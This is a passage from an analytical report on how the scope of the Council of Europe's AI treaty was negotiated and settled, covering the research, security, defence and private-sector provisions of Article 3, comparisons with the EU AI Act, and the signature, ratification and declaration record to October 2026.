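The words "and development" matter most to companies. Suppose the face-recognition vendor is training an unreleased product on millions of photographs from social media. Few people would call this scientific research. If the treaty excluded only research, a state would have duties regarding the product from the start, provided the treaty covered private companies. If it also excluded development, those duties would begin only when the vendor tested or used the system in a potentially harmful way.

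By then, the vendor would have chosen the photographs, which largely determine how accurate the system is for different groups. Collecting them may also have violated people's privacy before any test, and it is doubtful whether training a system counts as "using" it. Data protection law could still apply, but the AI treaty would add nothing when the design is easiest to change.

Civil society groups wanted duties to apply across the whole AI lifecycle, and some asked for mandatory impact assessments at the design stage. Government officials told Hoxtell that detailed rules on research would stifle innovation and that the treaty should concentrate on deployment, when the risks become real. Their argument is reasonable for exploratory work that may never lead to a product, but less convincing for a commercial system close to release. Treating research and development as one category was therefore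 a large concession.

Another safeguard for experiments had weakened. The July draft obliged each Party to provide a controlled environment, under official supervision, for testing AI systems in research and innovation. The December version mostly encouraged Parties to do so, and several alternatives were still in brackets.

*Softening Stance* reports that the text of 26 January excluded research activities and that negotiators might extend the exclusion to development. If this is accurate, they had moved towards a general exclusion but had not yet decided whether it would cover development, the point that mattered most to companies. The account does not mention whether the treaty would still have covered potentially harmful tests.

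### Were the exemptions wider than the AI Act's?

Digital Watch and *Softening Stance* both report that the exemptions for national security, defence and law enforcement had become broader than those in the AI Act, and attribute this to the Commission's wish to align the two texts. Both rely on the same Euractiv article. The text of 26 January is not public, so the December draft is the best available text to check their claim against.

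The December draft does not support the claim on national security. Article 2 of the final AI Act excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. It does not require the interest to be essential or make the exclusion depend on respect for human rights. All four treaty options included a human rights condition, and three also required an essential interest. Even Option B, the most permissive, was stricter than the AI Act in this respect.

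The claim is stronger for defence. Both texts exclude defence without conditions, but the treaty clause lacked the AI Act's word "exclusively". Under the AI Act, a vendor that sells the same face-recognition system to the army and to shops must still meet the rules for the civilian product. Read literally, the treaty clause could have excluded the whole system because the army used it. This matches the reported concern about loopholes for systems with both civilian and military uses.

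It fits less well with the blame placed on the Commission. According to Digital Watch, in early January the Commission supported an exclusion for systems developed *exclusively* for national security and defence. This was narrower than the draft's existing defence clause. A wish to match the AI Act can explain why the Commission wanted exemptions, but not why the treaty's exemptions would have gone further.

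The December draft had no exemption for law enforcement. Squire Patton Boggs report that the Commission demanded one, so negotiators may have added it in January. If they did, the exemption would have gone well beyond the AI Act, which applies to the police and classifies many of their systems as high-risk, with some special exceptions.

On research, the two texts were fairly close. The AI Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions. Option A would have gone slightly further by covering any test that could interfere with rights, even in a laboratory. The AI Act also subjects development work to scrutiny once a product is ready for sale, which the treaty did not spell out. A company that wants to sell a high-risk system must document how it built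 the system and chose its training data.

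## What the final treaty and later declarations show

### The agreement of March 2024

The committee settled the treaty's scope at its tenth plenary in Strasbourg, from 11 to 14 March 2024. Schneider asked delegations to show the flexibility needed for an agreement, and Juncher said only a few provisions were still open. According to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the Drafting Group prepared the text and the plenary approved it. The Secretariat again recorded no government's position, and it did not explain how the negotiators reached a deal.

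Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, gave a fuller account in a Council of Europe report of 16 April assessing the result. Shortly before the plenary, delegates received a draft with new options for opting out. One let a state exclude companies only under strict conditions, and still required appropriate steps against the risks they created. The Drafting Group then introduced a different system "at the very last stages", which left the plenary no time for serious analysis or debate. Ævarsdóttir could not attend the drafting sessions, so her account is good evidence of what the plenary received and when, but not of who proposed it.

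The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), an observer on the committee, read out a statement of concern on 14 March. ENNHRI welcomed the provisions on complaints, human dignity and public consultation. But it argued that treating companies separately, possibly through non-binding rules, left "an important protection gap", and that the treaty should have covered national security. It also criticised phrases such as "seek to ensure" and the lack of clear criteria for banning AI systems. CAIDP joined the statement, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, joined part of it. The committee took note and sent the text to the Committee of Ministers.

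The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) says it approved its opinion unanimously in April. The draft opinion proposed changes to several articles, including those on security and defence. Ministers made none of these changes before adopting the treaty on 17 May.

### Article 3 beside the January options

The table compares Article 3 as adopted (Council of Europe, 2024) with the closest wording in the December draft. The links between the two are inferences from the wording. The committee's Secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that the preparatory works, including states' positions, were not public.

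| Paragraph | Final rule | Closest December text | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(1)(a) | The treaty applies to public authorities and "private actors acting on their behalf" | Option B on companies | Almost none |
| 3(1)(b) | Each Party must "address risks and impacts" from other private actors | Option C on companies | No "progressively"; each Party must declare its method |
| 3(2) | A Party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" | Option A on security, with elements of B | No "essential"; "with the understanding that" replaces "if" |
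| 3(3) | Research and development are outside the treaty until a system is available for use, except for potentially harmful tests | Option A on research | An express limit to unreleased systems |
| 3(4) | "Matters relating to national defence" are outside the treaty | The single defence proposal | "Matters" replaces AI systems used for defence |

The phrase "address risks and impacts" appears to come from Option C, possibly through the conditional opt-out that delegates received before the March plenary. The declaration looks more like the American proposal, under which states would also have declared how far the treaty applied to companies. However, a Party cannot use its declaration to avoid the duty entirely. It must either apply the treaty's substantive duties (Chapters II to VI) to private actors or take "other appropriate measures".

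The Explanatory Report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) is an aid to understanding the text, not an authoritative interpretation. It says that a government must do more than acknowledge the risks from private AI, but need not pass a new law and may use administrative or even voluntary measures. The drafters also expect governments that choose "other appropriate measures" to develop their approach over time, which keeps some of the idea behind "progressively", but only as an expectation.

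The final security exemption is broader than Option A. It covers any national security interest, essential or not, and an activity need only be "related to" protecting that interest, not necessary for it. Unlike Option B, it does not expressly let a government decide for itself whether an activity qualifies.

The Explanatory Report adds some limits. A system with both civilian and military or security uses remains covered when it is used for civilian purposes. Ordinary police work also remains covered unless national security is at stake, so the treaty lacks the general law enforcement exemption that the Commission had reportedly demanded. In the earlier example, the intelligence agency could search for the spy without applying the treaty, but a police force using the same software to find a shoplifter would have to apply it.

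The research exemption keeps the words "and development", so a vendor can train a commercial face-recognition product before the treaty's duties apply to it. Karolína Babická and Cristina Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, object to this in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*. They argue that without an early check, developers can create systems that violate human rights by default.

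The Explanatory Report partly answers them. According to the report, once systems are available for use, they should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to their design and development". A government could therefore require the vendor to justify its choice of training photographs when the product came out. By then the vendor would already have collected them, and the treaty would not protect people whose photographs were used in a product that never reached the market.

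For defence, the drafters used a sentence from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's work. The exclusion now covers defence matters rather than particular systems, so an army's purchase of a product should no longer exempt police use of it, as it could have under the December clause. The exclusion still has no conditions, although the drafters note that international law continues to apply to military AI.

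The final text also shows that some of the losses reported in January were temporary or partial. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", and the articles on accountability and privacy use the firm verb "ensure". Article 12 mentions trust in the outputs of AI systems, though Parties need only "promote" it, as appropriate. The separate article on health and the environment did not return. Health appears only in the preamble, and the environment appears only there and in the article on public consultation.

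### Did the compromise bring countries in?

All five countries that had reportedly threatened to stay out of a treaty covering private companies have signed the Convention. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan followed on 11 February 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026: the EU, 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and five of the 11 observer states that took part in the negotiations. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

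The signatures are good evidence that these five governments could accept the compromise, but weaker evidence that they would have rejected anything stricter, since no public document shows how they responded to the conditional opt-out. Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A but would have accepted that opt-out, because the treaty would still have covered companies by default. Signing also commits a government to little beyond not undermining the treaty's purpose. The government need not carry out the treaty's duties until it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force.

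Only the EU had ratified the treaty by 23 October 2026. It did so on 15 May at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU's Commission had wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. None of the governments that had wanted to leave companies out had ratified the compromise.

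To enter into force, the treaty requires five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), in which EU governments approved the ratification, provides that only the EU itself, not its member states, should become a Party. Under this plan, the three must come from Council of Europe members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the database entry, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

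Supporters of the compromise mainly emphasized its potential reach. *Text of first legally binding global instrument to address risks* (2024), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), called the March text "an effective legal framework at the global level". Global Partners Digital thought the treaty would have a wider global reach than the AI Act and a clearer focus on human rights. Ævarsdóttir also accepted that a treaty for countries with different legal traditions had to be flexible. These arguments for the design are reasonable, but the treaty will have global reach only if countries outside Europe ratify it.

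### What governments have promised about companies

The Dutch database shows declarations about private companies from only three signatories. Norway made the simplest and strongest of these when it signed, declaring that it "shall apply the principles and obligations" in Chapters II to VI to private actors, with no exceptions.

When it signed in May 2025, Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", one of the two methods open to it. Its declaration closely follows the treaty's wording and does not name a law, a regulator or any other measure that Ukraine will use.

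The EU will apply the same chapters as Norway, and its declaration refers to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. But EU governments decided that only the AI Act and, where relevant, other EU law should implement the treaty, so ratification is unlikely to give companies in the EU many new duties. It does turn rules that the EU could previously have repealed freely into part of a promise to other countries.

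If the treaty were in force and Norway, the EU and Ukraine had all ratified it, Norway would have to apply the treaty's duties on equality, remedies and risk management to the retailer that ranks job applicants. The EU would rely on its discrimination law and on the AI Act, which classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Ukraine would have to address the risk to applicants, but could begin with guidance or a voluntary code.

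The other 18 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have not declared a choice, and they may wait until they ratify to do so. So far, they have not promised to apply the treaty's chapters to companies or to take any particular alternative measures. If they ratify, they must declare a choice and address the risks from private AI whichever method they choose. Article 3 does not specify what happens if a government ratifies without making a declaration, whereas the opt-in and the opt-out would both have given a clear answer.

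Stoyanova doubts whether the two methods differ much in practice, because a Party can use legislative, administrative or other measures under either. That is true of the form of the measures, but it understates the difference in their content. Chapters II to VI include specific duties, such as giving people a way to complain and keeping records of risks. Other Parties could compare Norway's rules for companies with these duties, but they would have much less to compare Ukraine's measures with. Babická and Giacomin similarly object that the treaty does not define "other appropriate measures".

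A Party can also change its declaration at any time. Norway could move to the weaker method after a change of government, and the United States could move to the stronger one if Congress passed a law. The treaty forbids reservations, except that a federal state may limit its obligations to fit the division of power between its central government and its constituent states. The treaty must still bind the central government. This exception could matter in the United States and Canada, where states and provinces regulate many companies.

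The main safeguard is that each Party must report, within two years of joining and periodically after that, what it has done about public and private AI. Ævarsdóttir thought this compensated for the unequal treatment of companies, and hoped that pressure from other governments would lead to stronger rules. The Assembly asked every Council of Europe member to apply the treaty fully to companies. So far, Norway has done so in its declaration and Ukraine has not.

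Follow-up bodies have strengthened other treaties over time. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, was disappointed by the AI treaty's final text. In comments that Ævarsdóttir quotes, he credits the committees for the organisation's conventions on data protection and cybercrime with helping to make those conventions global benchmarks. The AI treaty's Conference of the Parties could do the same, but it can make only recommendations on how to interpret the treaty, and it cannot begin work until the treaty is in force.

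### Do the conditions on the security exemption constrain anyone?

Under Article 3(2), security activities are expected to respect applicable international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions and processes. The drafters explain that any interference with human rights must have a legal basis and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. Most of these limits already bind governments under other treaties. The reference to democratic institutions could add something new, although the drafters tie it to each country's domestic law.

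The change from "if" to "with the understanding that" also makes the consequences of a violation less certain. An agency that broke human rights law would have lost the exemption under the December wording. Under the final wording, a government could argue that the exemption still applies and that any violation is a matter for other treaties. The drafters' explanation that security activities "must" comply supports the stricter reading, but it is not binding.

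Enforcement is a larger problem. Ævarsdóttir points out that the reporting duty does not cover the security exemption, so a government never has to explain when or why it uses the exemption. The treaty has no court of its own, and Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. If the railway station system wrongly identified a passenger as the spy, the passenger might be able to complain under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the AI treaty would not require the agency to have kept the records that could help prove the mistake.

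In a recital to its 2026 decision, the Council of the European Union tells the Commission to "refrain from discussing or taking any position" on national security activities at the Conference of the Parties. The recital describes these activities as excluded from the treaty and does not mention the conditions on that exclusion. The EU will also seek 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state, which would give the most votes to a Party that takes no position on national security activities.

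The effect goes further for EU member states. They will not be Parties themselves, and the decision describes national security as the responsibility of each state alone, so it seems that no Party could answer at the Conference for how a French or German intelligence service meets the conditions. Those services remain subject to the European Convention on Human Rights, as they were before the AI treaty.

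Babická and Giacomin contrast the exemption with the stricter tests in that older convention. They fear that governments will use the exemption to avoid their human rights obligations, but acknowledge that the European Court of Human Rights has been inconsistent in security cases and has sometimes given governments wide discretion. ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* criticises the treaty for letting states exclude all AI systems used to protect national security. The text supports this reading for the duties that the treaty itself creates.

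The Assembly wanted to replace the exemption with a power to restrict the treaty's provisions where AI activities were necessary for national security or defence. According to EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate*, UN human rights officials echoed the Assembly's amendments. But Ævarsdóttir based the wording on Option C and kept that option's weakness, which was that the restriction itself did not have to be necessary.

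The EDPS warned more broadly before the final plenary that the draft could prove "a missed opportunity". It objected, among other things, that the draft did not ban any uses of AI. The final treaty does not ban any either. It only requires each Party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The absence of bans also weakens the security conditions, because a critic of a surveillance programme cannot point to a practice that the treaty forbids everywhere.

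EU governments can reply that the treaty was never meant to supervise intelligence services, and that courts already apply human rights law to those services. This is a fair defence in countries with strong courts and independent oversight, but it does not address the American officials' reported concern about governments with poor human rights records joining the treaty. The treaty offers some protection against this, because a country that did not take part in the negotiations can join only with the unanimous consent of the existing Parties.
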